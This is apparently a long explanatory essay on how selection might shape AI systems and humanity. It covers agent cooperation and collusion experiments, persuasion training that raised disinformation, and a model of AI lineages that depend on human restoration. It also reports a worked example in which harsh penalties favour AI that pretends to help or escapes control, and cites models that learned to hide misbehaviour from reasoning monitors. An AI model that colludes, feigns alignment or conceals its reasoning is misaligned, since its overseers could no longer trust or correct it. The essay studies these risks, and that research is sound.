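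*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) used language-model agents to simulate the evolution of moral types. Agents survived mainly by cooperating and helping one another, but the most successful type depended on how hard it was to judge others. When judgement was difficult, agents that cooperated with everyone had an advantage because nobody could misread their behaviour. The simulation was about human morality, so its agents needed one another in ways that AI systems might not.

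Cooperation between AI systems is also not always good for people. Vallinder and Hughes say that we wouldn't want AI agents to collude against humans. In their game, the agents' cooperation couldn't harm any outsiders.

### Training models to win an audience

Commercial competition can also change a model through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 different people who each chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

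After the second version of the training, Llama's sales pitches beat the original model's about 56 per cent of the time. Real people preferred the trained model's pitches at almost the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons. But when GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content, it usually found more after training, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after this version of the training.

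| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

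Some relative increases are small in absolute terms. Misleading claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40 per cent, but that was only about four more pitches among the 1,024 products tested. Qwen's sales also barely improved. The near-tripling of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is more worrying, but Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Populist language is a debatable sign of misalignment, since a populist message can be truthful.

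El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales claims and populism still increased by almost a fifth on average, but election disinformation didn't change overall and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect therefore depends on the audience, and real customers might punish false claims more than the simulated ones did because they can check facts elsewhere and learn from experience.

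This study selected messages rather than AI systems, and neither model replaced the other. The researchers compared each trained model with its original version, not with one trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change may have come from the extra training itself rather than the audience's preferences. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless suggests studying training on human feedback as a form of cultural selection. The comparison is useful because people keep some behaviours and discard others, but it doesn't show that deceptive systems leave more copies. For that to happen, developers would also have to keep the misleading models and customers would have to prefer them.

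### Agents that learn from rewards during use

An agent can also change without further training if it keeps a record of what has worked. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents maths problems that they could solve directly or with a coding tool. Using the tool took 0.7 points off an agent's score, and solving a problem directly took off 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On easy problems that the agent could solve either way, avoiding the tool doubled its score from 0.5 to 1. On hard problems, the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

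The researchers gave the agents several rounds of easy problems and tested them on hard ones. A version of Qwen3-4B that they had trained to use the tool used it on 57 per cent of hard problems at first, but on only 17 per cent after five rounds. Its accuracy fell from 59 to 45 per cent. The model had learned to use the tool less, which was sensible for easy problems but didn't work for hard ones. It failed to do what its developers intended, but this isn't evidence of selfishness.

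In another experiment, eight agents decided whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did. The other agents' capital stayed the same. When success required four colluders, 77 per cent of agents colluded at first without training against collusion, and 36 per cent did after the more effective of two kinds of training. Collusion spread over the next rounds as agents saw it succeed. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures often led agents to stop colluding almost entirely.

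In these experiments, no agent left more copies of itself than any other. The behaviour spread because agents saw that it earned rewards, so changing the rewards could also reverse it. The effects of training sometimes lasted. In a bargaining game, agents that the researchers had trained to stay in their assigned roles rarely broke role over six rounds, while other models did so more often as the game went on.

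Learning from others can also protect cooperation. In Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues' *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), small groups of simulated agents learned to water a nutritious plant and weed around it. In larger groups, cheats exploited this work and made farming unstable. When agents could pass successful farming on to later generations, the cheats no longer took over.

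### When AI systems choose for people

AI systems may increasingly choose products as well as sell them. In *AI–AI bias* (PNAS, 2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues showed language models, including GPT-4, pairs of descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did.

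The study didn't let successful writers multiply, so that preference alone isn't selection. But if people let AI assistants do their shopping, sellers whose descriptions appealed to those assistants would sell more, and other sellers would have reason to copy them. El and Zou point out that in such a market, training a sales model on simulated customers would closely match the conditions in which it was used. Selection would then favour systems that were good at persuading other AIs, and people would benefit only if their assistants preferred the products that were best for those people.

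## Would dependence on humans make AI helpful to them?

AI systems that traded mostly with one another would still depend on people to build and repair their computers. Samuel Butler thought this kind of dependence would protect people. In his 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, he wrote that machines would treat people kindly because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". He argued that if every animal in Britain died and no ship could reach the country, many people would starve, and that machines would do at least as badly if humanity disappeared.

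Butler added that this would hold only until machines could reproduce without people, and he expected people to want such machines. He ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. Two years later he argued in the same newspaper that machines were extra limbs for people rather than a rival race. In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he told Darwin that the chapter on machines in his novel *Erewhon* was an exercise in defending an absurd proposition.

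Farmer and Belin (1991) took the idea more seriously, urging people in *Artificial Life* to start shaping artificial organisms before they spread. Computer viruses and genetically engineered organisms needed people to create them, but Farmer and Belin thought money would drive people to build self-reproducing machines. They mentioned a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the moon and make copies of themselves, starting from 100 tonnes of equipment.

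In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the financial economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao cite this essay as an early warning that AI's dependence on people could give way to autonomous systems that modify themselves. They also ask whether dependence would favour helpful AI even while it lasted.

### Why needing people isn't enough

Selection favours helping only if the lineage that helps gets something its competitors don't. An AI lineage that helps people maintain the electricity grid uses its own resources to do so, but its competitors get the electricity too. A strain of rhizobia that fixes nitrogen for a plant has the same problem if the plant treats every strain alike.

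In the model, each AI system either helps humans by providing a service, which takes resources it could have used to make copies, or is self-directed and uses all its resources for copying. Lo and Zhao use "alignment" to mean only this help, whatever the system's goals. Each lineage inherits a policy that sets what share of its systems help. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year.

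Systems in a lineage share weights, data centres and power supplies, so one failure can stop all of them at once. They then can't make more copies until they are restored. If people restore the helpful ones first, helping benefits the lineage after a failure, even though it is a slight disadvantage in every normal generation.

### A worked illustration

In this invented example, a generation is normal with probability 0.8 and has a failure with probability 0.2. In a normal generation, a self-directed system leaves 3 copies and a helpful one leaves 2. In a failure, people restore only helpful systems, so a self-directed system leaves none and a helpful one leaves 1.

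If a share *f* of a lineage's systems help, the lineage multiplies by 3 − *f* in a normal generation and by *f* in a failure. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, its long-run rate is the average of the logarithms:

0.8 × ln(3 − *f*) + 0.2 × ln(*f*)

Long-run growth is highest when *f*, the share of systems that help, is 0.6. A lineage in which no systems help leaves more copies per generation on average (2.4, compared with 2.04 when *f* is 0.6), but the first failure wipes it out. The table shows how much each lineage grows over ten generations, including two with failures.

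| Share of systems that help | If humans restore only helpful systems | If humans restore self-directed systems half as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Extinct | 1,640 times |
| 30% | 254 times | 1,193 times |
| 60% | 396 times | 704 times |
| 100% | 256 times | 256 times |

In the last column, people restore half a copy of each self-directed system. A lineage can then survive failures without any helpful systems, so the best helpful share falls from 60 per cent to zero, although the AI still depends on people to recover from every failure.

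### How accurate people must be, and how much AI can repair itself

Lo and Zhao derive a general formula for the helpful share that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth. When people's only reward is restoration after failures, it is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a failure in each generation, and c is the fraction of its copies a system gives up by helping. People restore a helpful system with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. The number of copies a system can restore by itself is a, and the number people restore when they help it is h. The best share is zero if the result is negative and 1 if the result is above 1.

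The value of helping as insurance is p/c, which is 0.6 in the illustration. The next term subtracts for misdirected help, which is the restoration people give to self-directed systems, and the last subtracts for what AI can do without people. If people restore self-directed systems half as well, s is 2/3 and the deduction for misdirected help is 0.8, which is more than the full insurance value.

The table compares the illustration with an example from Lo and Zhao in which failures are rarer and helping is cheaper.

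| | Illustration | Rarer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per generation | 20% | 2% |
| Copies given up by helping | 33% | 10% |
| Highest possible helpful share | 60% | 20% |
| Accuracy that humans must exceed, if AI can't restore itself | 70% | 86% |
| Self-restoration that ends helping, as a share of human capacity, if humans make no mistakes | 75% | 20% |

An AI that helps humans so that they will restore it after a failure has less reason to help if it rarely fails. Engineers are also likely to restore systems after a technical failure whether or not those systems had helped people. When a data centre loses power, for example, they restart everything that was running. Regulators who had shut down a family of models after a scandal might be more selective about which ones could return.

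People can also reward helpful systems in normal times, which can support much more help. If the reward multiplied by 2s − 1 is at least the cost of helping, the best share is 100 per cent. This resembles Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with accuracy in place of relatedness. In the illustration, helping costs one copy, so if people were 90 per cent accurate, a reward worth 1.25 copies would be enough.

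Customers already provide such rewards when they pay for useful AI, and developers use the money to run more of it. Helping people may then put AI at less of a disadvantage than Lo and Zhao assume, or at no net disadvantage. But customers may also reward systems that deceive them or harm other people.

### How AI could stop needing help

An AI lineage could put resources into backups instead of helping people. Suppose giving up one copy to help people saves one copy in a failure, while putting the same resources into backups saves 1.1. Selection would then favour backups, and the best share to devote to helping would drop straight to zero. If the AI could restore itself without using resources, helping would instead decline gradually as that capacity grew.

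AI systems can also become less dependent on humans without better technology, if their number grows. Suppose people can restore a total of 1,000 copies after a failure, and each AI system can restore a tenth of a copy by itself. With perfect accuracy and the other numbers from the illustration, the best helpful share is 52 per cent when there are 1,000 systems, 20 per cent when there are 5,000, and zero when there are 7,500. The share falls because the same amount of human help is divided among more systems. This population would keep growing even if humans restored nothing, so it would eventually stop helping for good.

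That calculation assumes that repairing one system leaves less help for the others. This is true of replacing damaged chips, but a software patch can repair every copy of a model at once, and each copy benefits no less when there are more of them.

### What the model assumes

A lineage can insure itself with a mixture of helping and not helping only if its systems act differently from one another. Copies of one model often behave alike, and a single deployed product may coordinate many of them. Lo and Zhao show that if all the systems in a lineage act together, the best policy is almost always for all of them to help or for none to. In the illustration, the lineage would still help fully while it depended completely on people, but helping would disappear once AI could restore about a quarter as many copies as people could, rather than three-quarters as when the systems can act differently.

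The model also assumes that nobody restores the systems a failure destroys. Companies can store an AI system's weights cheaply, which would make permanent loss rare. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that would let anyone estimate how often such loss happens.

Lo and Zhao support their model with proofs and simulations but haven't tested it on real AI lineages. They describe its thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. The systems in the model don't plan, bargain or try to influence the people who judge them, and the model leaves out the companies that decide which systems to run.

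### Do people reward cooperative machines?

The mechanism works only if people treat helpful AI better than self-directed AI. To do that, they have to check how AI behaves, which takes time and money. If AI behaves better as a result, everyone benefits, including people who don't check. In the model, people inherit a tendency to check or not to check. If both groups benefit equally, those who don't check have more children, and checking dies out.

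Checking can survive when checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people already check. In the illustration, if checkers are 90 per cent accurate and everyone else restores AI at random, more than half of people must check before selection favours any helping.

This is a real free-rider problem, but people don't usually solve such problems through inheritance. Governments can tax everyone to pay for inspectors, as they do for food safety, and people can take up habits their parents didn't have. AI might also change a great deal before differences in family size had much effect.

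*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments that offer some evidence about how people treat machines now. Participants were told whether they were playing economic games with a person or an AI. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The AI played as people typically did.

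| Game | Share who cooperated with a person | Share who cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, as second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person, so distrust doesn't explain why they cooperated less with it. In the stag hunt, where a player who betrays a cooperative partner also ends up with fewer points, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People seem to have cooperated less with AI when they could profit by betraying it, and they reported feeling guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI. Their lack of guilt may be reasonable, since a machine without feelings loses nothing it cares about. But if people treated AI this way when deciding which systems to copy, helpful systems would spread less.

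These results don't show how accurately people reward AI. To measure that, we would also need to know how people treat a selfish AI in the same position, but in the Trust game a selfish first player ends the game before the second can respond.

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared different kinds of AI in a later experiment. The 1,152 participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. Players exchanged messages before each round, and participants knew whether their partner was a person or a language model. The researchers instructed some AI agents to assist their partner, some to pursue only their own interest, and some to be "fair", which meant balancing their own interest against the joint one with a slight preference for their own.

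People cooperated with the fair agents as much as they did with other people. Cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower than that with the agents that always cooperated, and about one standard deviation lower with the selfish agents. People therefore treated the cooperative agents better than the selfish ones, as Lo and Zhao's mechanism requires, but they treated the fair agents better still, even though these sometimes broke their promises to cooperate.

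If people's cooperation determined which agents were copied, selection might favour agents that were fairly helpful over those that were always helpful. Participants who played with the cooperative agents disagreed about whether others would return the help or exploit it. Wang and colleagues gave people a new partner each round, so an agent couldn't punish a partner who had exploited it. Repeated exchange limits cheating between some species, and it might also limit the exploitation of helpful agents.

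Neither experiment let people's choices affect which AI systems survived. The participants played for small payments, while companies and governments will make most decisions about which AI systems to run. Those decisions may depend more on price and performance than on gratitude or fairness.

### Would some help be enough?

Selection could favour some helping but not enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow slowly without AI, that helpful systems speed up this growth, and that self-directed systems slow or reverse it. Both effects become larger as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. If there is no limit to this influence, the helpful share that people need is

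harm / (benefit + harm)

where each term is the effect of a single system. If a self-directed system does as much harm as a helpful one does good, people need at least half of all systems to help. If it does twice as much harm, they need two-thirds. A helpful share of 60 per cent would be enough in the first case but not in the second, and in that case the human population would eventually shrink to nothing if AI could outgrow it without human restoration.

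Complete dependence gives people some protection even when AI doesn't help them enough. If AI can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population restores fewer failed systems. The AI population then falls too and does less harm, so people can recover. This is the model's closest result to Butler's idea, though the protection comes from AI systems failing and doesn't require them to be kind. Lo and Zhao prove only that human numbers don't shrink towards zero for good. They could still fall very low, and a real population of a few hundred might not recover.

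The outcome is less certain when AI can partly restore itself and human restoration capacity depends on the number of people. A growing human population can do more for AI, which makes helping more worthwhile and lets the population grow further. A shrinking population has the opposite effect. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of failures, the helpful share rose within ten human generations above the level people needed. In one successful run, five failures in the first human generation slowed AI's growth long enough for people to gain ground. An unsuccessful run had only one failure in that generation.

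The real values are hard to estimate, so Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of failure rates, costs, accuracy and required help from illustrative ranges. Selection favoured enough helping in only 2.4 per cent of them, even though they assumed that AI could not restore itself. Adding a reward for helping in normal times, worth 20 per cent of a system's usual number of copies, raised this to 36 per cent. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and aren't real-world probabilities, but they suggest that rewarding useful work as it happens would achieve more than helping AI recover from rare failures.

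Population growth is also an odd measure of how AI affects people. Birth rates have fallen in most rich countries while people have become healthier and lived longer. AI could greatly improve people's lives without increasing the population. It could also take away people's freedom while keeping the population up.

### Can people make AI helpful by controlling its copying?

While people still decide which AI systems to copy, they can make fewer copies of those they judge to be self-directed, so they don't have to rely on AI's need for restoration. But stronger penalties don't always favour more helpful AI. In an example from Lo and Zhao, helping reduces a system's copies by 10 per cent, and evaluators misjudge one honest system in ten. A system can also fool the evaluators every time, which reduces its copies by 15 per cent, or escape their control, which reduces them by 20 per cent. The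 table shows how many copies each type leaves for every 100 it could otherwise have made.

| Penalty for being judged self-directed | Openly self-directed | Helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 |
| 30% | 73 | 87 | 85 | 80 |
| 90% | 19 | 82 | 85 | 80 |

In this example, helping is the best policy only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty leaves self-direction as the best policy, while a stronger one favours pretending to help, because evaluators sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake but never catch the pretenders. If evaluators misjudged only one helpful system in twenty, and pretending still carried a 15 per cent disadvantage, no penalty would be severe enough to favour pretending. Better evaluation can therefore make helping the best policy in cases where harsher punishment can't.

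Language models have already responded to penalties in a similar way. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Training caused this change, not competition between lineages, but the penalty favoured concealment in both cases.

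Even when control works, its effects may fade after it ends. Suppose people then treat all AI alike, and helping reduces a system's copies by 5 per cent in normal times. After 50 AI generations, or about one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful systems to self-directed ones would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value. The decline can also be slow enough to mislead people. In three simulations in which people still favoured helpful systems to some extent, the average helpful share was at least 87 per cent during the first human generation. It eventually settled between 20 and 48 per cent, typically taking 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels.

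### The gradual loss of human influence

People can control AI only if they can manage without it, at least for a while. Lo and Zhao model this as a choice between relying on AI and keeping independent skills, which are a disadvantage in normal times but essential when AI fails. If AI fails in one human generation in ten and independence reduces people's reproductive success by 30 per cent, selection favours independence in only a third of people. If AI became more reliable, that share would fall further, and so would people's ability to enforce penalties.

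Reliable technology can erode such skills within a lifetime, even though people do not pass them on mainly through their genes. A hospital that has used AI to read scans for twenty years may have few doctors left who can read them unaided. Its managers would then hesitate to switch the AI off, even if they had reason to distrust it.

Lo and Zhao compare this with what Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment, in which growing reliance on AI slowly erodes human influence. Kulveit and colleagues worry about both AI systems and institutions that stop needing people. Governments have reason to keep people healthy and educated partly because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Companies need employees and customers. If AI did most of the work and fighting, and governments raised most of their money by taxing AI, those reasons would weaken even if every AI system did exactly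 what its operators wanted.

Butler's argument has a counterpart in human politics. Some oil-rich governments already depend very little on taxing their citizens, and political scientists disagree about how much this reduces their accountability. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

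## Could humans and AI become one evolutionary unit?

Humans and AI might come to depend on each other so completely that they stopped being separate parties. Evolution has produced such mergers before in major transitions, when formerly independent units come to reproduce as parts of a larger one. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals, and solitary insects into colonies with one queen. If this happened to humans and AI, selection would act on the combination. People would then have to ask what their place in it was, as well as whether AI would leave them alone.

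### How a bacterium became part of the cell

Mitochondria are structures in the cells of animals, plants and fungi that release most of the energy in food. They descend from a bacterium that began living inside another microbe, an archaeon, probably between 1.5 and 2 billion years ago.

Free-living relatives of that bacterium typically have thousands of genes. A human mitochondrion has 37, and only 13 of those code for proteins, though it needs more than a thousand proteins to work. The bacterium lost many genes because its host already supplied what they made, and others moved to the host's chromosomes. When a mitochondrion broke open, pieces of its DNA sometimes ended up in the nucleus, and once a copy worked there, the original was no longer necessary. The host cell now makes nearly all of the mitochondrion's proteins, and the mitochondrion can't live outside the cell.

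Mitochondria still divide many times during an animal's life, but usually only those in the mother's eggs reach the next generation. Inheriting them from one parent limits conflict. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) notes that if offspring received mitochondria from both parents, nothing would prevent harmful mitochondrial mutations from spreading. A mutant that multiplied quickly and did little work could enter a new family line at every mating. When only the mother passes on mitochondria, the mutant stays in the family line it weakens.

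Some conflict remains even so. Suppose a plant makes 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100. A mutation in its mitochondria then stops it making pollen, and it uses the saved resources to make 110 seeds. Mitochondria are usually inherited only through seeds, so the mutation lets them reach 10 per cent more offspring. But a gene in the nucleus reaches, on average, half of all the plant's offspring, so its number of copies falls from 100 to 55. Botanists have found mutations of this kind in many plants, along with nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

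### What turns partners into one unit

Selection can act on two partners as one unit only if they reproduce together, so that offspring inherit the combination their parents had. The partners also have to stay together long enough for each to depend on the other's success. And something has to suppress competition among the parts, or the part that multiplies fastest can take over at the expense of the whole.

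Partners that have only just met have no way of reproducing together. Rainey thinks outside circumstances can supply one, a process he calls ecological scaffolding. In an experiment he reports, researchers mixed two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green, and put the mixtures in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept 30 mixtures, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used these to start the next 60. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green strain had displaced the red one in every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures with the most even balance of colours, both strains survived.

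The researchers had made each strain's future depend on the mixture it was in; the bacteria themselves had not begun to cooperate. Rainey expects that with more time, mutations that kept the balance steady would spread until the mixtures could persist without outside selection. Mathematical models support this, but the experiment shows only that outside selection can maintain both strains.

### Devices that children inherit

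Rainey proposes that a law or custom could do the same for people and AI. Every person would have to carry an AI device and copy what it had learned onto a new device for each child. Because children would inherit the combination of person and device, these pairs would meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Rainey thinks selection would then make people more dependent on their devices, until nobody had to enforce the rule.

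Parents already pass on old phones with their apps and subscriptions. A child could also inherit a hammer, which can affect its owner's survival too but hardly responds to its user. Because AI can learn from a person and change what that person does, Rainey expects dependence to develop much faster. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue containing his article, places this among the more speculative lines of enquiry.

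If AI devices reproduced together with their owners, their spread would depend on their owners' survival, as it does for bacteria that pass from an insect to her eggs. But selection would favour devices whose owners had more children, whether or not those owners were better off. A device that kept its owner from learning about contraception might spread widely. Rainey also suggests, from the example of mitochondria, that inheritance from one parent would work best. If that parent were the mother, sons would not pass on their devices, and selection would favour devices that helped daughters at their brothers' expense.

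Today's AI is a long way from meeting these conditions:

| | Mitochondrion | Device copied to children by law | AI assistants today |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it reproduces | In the mother's eggs | When its owner has a child | Firms supply it to any user |
| How long the pair lasts | For life | For life, if people obey the law | Until the user switches |
| What limits competition among the parts | One-parent inheritance and nuclear genes | A ban on copying between families | Very little |

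The ban in the middle column matters because AI can spread between unrelated people. Suppose two assistants have 1,000 users each, children inherit their parents' assistant, and users of the first have 5 per cent more children. In the next generation, the first has 1,050 users and the second has 1,000. If the second then persuades a tenth of the first's users to switch, it has 1,105 users and the first has 945. The second can spread by attracting other people's children, so its success depends little on whether its own users have any.

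When a firm updates everyone to the same new model, it also removes differences between families that selection could have acted on. A child might still inherit a record of the family's conversations and preferences, but that record would be more like a possession than a part of the body.

AI also changes much faster than people, with perhaps 50 generations of models in one human generation. Speed alone doesn't rule out a merger, since mitochondria reproduce faster than their hosts. But a mutation in a muscle's mitochondria dies with the muscle, while a change to an AI model can reach millions of unrelated users in a day.

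### One AI for everyone

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, a 2025 opinion article in PNAS, Rainey and Hochberg argue that growing dependence could turn humans and AI into a single unit of selection. Instead of the family device in the earlier version of the proposal, they ask readers to imagine an AI that operates through institutions worldwide, learns from people and shapes them in return, but does not copy itself. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs in AI's influence on whom people marry, what jobs they get and how well they manage without it. People might eventually provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

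Natural selection needs a population, though, and a single worldwide system has no rivals. MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) interprets the argument as one about competition between cultures, each combined with its own AI. Those cultures would be rivals, but Rainey himself had argued two years earlier that human societies don't produce offspring societies the way beehives produce new hives. One society may replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain.

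Rainey accepts much of this objection in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). He writes that today's language models are broadly systems that persist and improve through retraining without reproducing. Such a system can change which people have children, but it falls largely outside what he counts as a new individual because the combination of humans and AI does not reproduce.

### When one partner begins as the other's product

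Mitochondria and their hosts were separate organisms before they merged, whereas people made AI. Rainey (2026) asks whether a lineage can produce something new from within itself and then merge with it, a process he calls an autogenic transition.

Something a lineage produces usually stays part of that lineage or serves it as a tool. A duplicated gene stays in the same genome, and language depends on the people who speak it. But a product can also become a separate lineage. Some tumours in dogs and Tasmanian devils spread from animal to animal and have long outlived the animals whose cells they came from. They now live as parasites on their hosts. Rainey thinks a product could instead become part of how its makers reproduce, and that people might not notice because they would still think of it as a tool.

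He describes two ways this could happen with AI. Children could inherit AI from their parents, as in his earlier proposal, or AI lineages could begin to reproduce by themselves and then form lasting partnerships with people. The second would need something to limit cheating, as mutualisms between species do.

Businesses might offer a faster way. They vary and compete but don't usually reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, someone could copy that system, recruit new staff and start a similar firm. Rainey expects such firms to keep people to the extent that they comply with the AI's routines. New firms could appear within months, without waiting for human generations. But the staff would resemble rhizobia, which each new plant picks up from the soil, more than mitochondria. A firm that can hire strangers doesn't need its employees to have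 children, so its success gives them none of the protection that shared reproduction would.

Thore Schönfeldt writes in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that it is still unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could come under this kind of selection. Rainey doesn't predict that they will. He aims to clarify how people could recognise such a transition, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*

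### Is merging the main source of complexity?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay on AI risk, argues more broadly that life becomes complex mainly through mergers. When organisms merge into a new kind of organism, biologists call it symbiogenesis. In *Computational Life* (2024), he and his colleagues filled a simulated "soup" with short programs made of random characters. Pairs of programs repeatedly joined end to end, ran and separated again, so each could overwrite part of the other. After thousands of rounds, programs that copied themselves often appeared and took over, even without random mutations. Agüera y Arcas argues that they formed when fragments that could copy a little merged into programs that could copy themselves in full. He sees people's growing dependence on technology, including AI, as the same kind of merger.

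The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group that explored symbiogenesis as an alternative to the usual stories in which AI either dominates or serves people.

Mergers have clearly produced some of life's complexity, but they aren't the only source. Animals and plants evolved from cells that stayed together after dividing, and duplicated genes can take on new functions without a merger. Even the role of the mitochondrion is uncertain. Rao (2026) explains in *Our Eukaryotic Moment* that some theories place its arrival near the start of the transition to complex cells, while in others the host was already fairly complex.

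Mergers may be important in evolution but very unlikely in any given case. Microbes have lived side by side for more than three billion years, yet all known mitochondria appear to descend from a single merger. The past importance of symbiosis is therefore weak evidence that humans and AI will merge.

### Do present trends amount to a major transition?

Müller and colleagues, who warned that AI might evolve beyond human control, also think it could bring about a major transition. In an abstract reprinted by The Living Library, they call the possible result "Life 2.0". They note that AI systems are growing larger and more complex, that new training methods reorganise how the systems process information, and that teams of agents make it harder to say what counts as one AI.

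The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks replies in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that the same things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, and he doesn't think people should treat them as evidence of a major transition yet. In his view, an entirely new realm of intelligent life would qualify, and so would a new kind of individual formed by people and machines that evolved together. He compares the second to people's relationship with their smartphones. At present, though, that relationship is mostly dependence, and people don't spread their phones' software by having children.

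In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) likewise argues that dependence doesn't show that people and AI have become one mind. A driver may be unable to find the way without a navigation system, yet the system remains an external aid. Shi ranks relations with AI on five levels, from occasional use to a shared system of memory and thought that both sides can revise. Shi considers the middle levels possible or already emerging, but finds no evidence of the highest. Shi also treats this question as separate from Rainey's, because many biological collectives evolve as units without having a mind.

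### What the parts lose

The mitochondrion's ancestor did extremely well in terms of fitness, since its descendants live in almost every animal, plant and fungus. But they depend on genes they don't control, and cells break down mitochondria that work badly. The cells of a body have also lost most of their independence. A human body kills tens of billions of its own cells every day, and a cell that starts multiplying outside the body's control can become a cancer.

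In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey writes that the parts lost autonomy in every known transition of this kind, though not equally. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which came to control the cell, while the bacterium supplied its energy. He warns that humans could end up in the bacterium's position, and that having created AI would not protect them, because selection on the combination would favour whichever part was better at coordinating the whole.

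Michael Hochberg is less worried. The Max Planck Institute quotes him as saying that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy but the result was a more complex and stable form of organisation. But that stability belongs to the whole. Losing autonomy presumably didn't matter to the bacteria that became mitochondria, whereas people care about choosing their work, their partners and whether to have children. *Cognition spaces* (2026) adds that the pressures on human–AI pairs might become "increasingly opaque to human values", in which case people could lose such choices without understanding why.

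Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer towards cooperative integration with AI while keeping human agency. Those aims may conflict, because the control that suppresses competition among the parts of an evolutionary unit also limits what each part can do. People could keep more independence by staying able to switch AI systems or do without them, but that would prevent a full merger.

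Being part of a larger organism doesn't guarantee a permanent place in it either. In 2016, biologists reported that a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla had no mitochondria at all. Its ancestors had them, but it had apparently acquired bacterial genes that did the one essential job it still needed mitochondria for.

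## Does long-run selection favour peaceful successors and civilisations?

Some writers accept that successors may displace humanity, yet look forward to what follows. They may mean that successors will treat humans well, that successors will be worth having even if humans disappear, or that nobody can prevent succession. Each claim can be true without the others. Succession might be unavoidable and still be bad. Successors might keep people comfortable but achieve nothing else, or they might spread science and music across the galaxy after letting humans starve.

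### Moravec, Lovelock and Sutton

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. He thought such successors would be worth having, but he didn't promise that humans would survive them. The machines would work for people for a time, then seek their own fortunes while their aged parents "silently fade away". He thought very little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about people, perhaps even the workings of individual minds.

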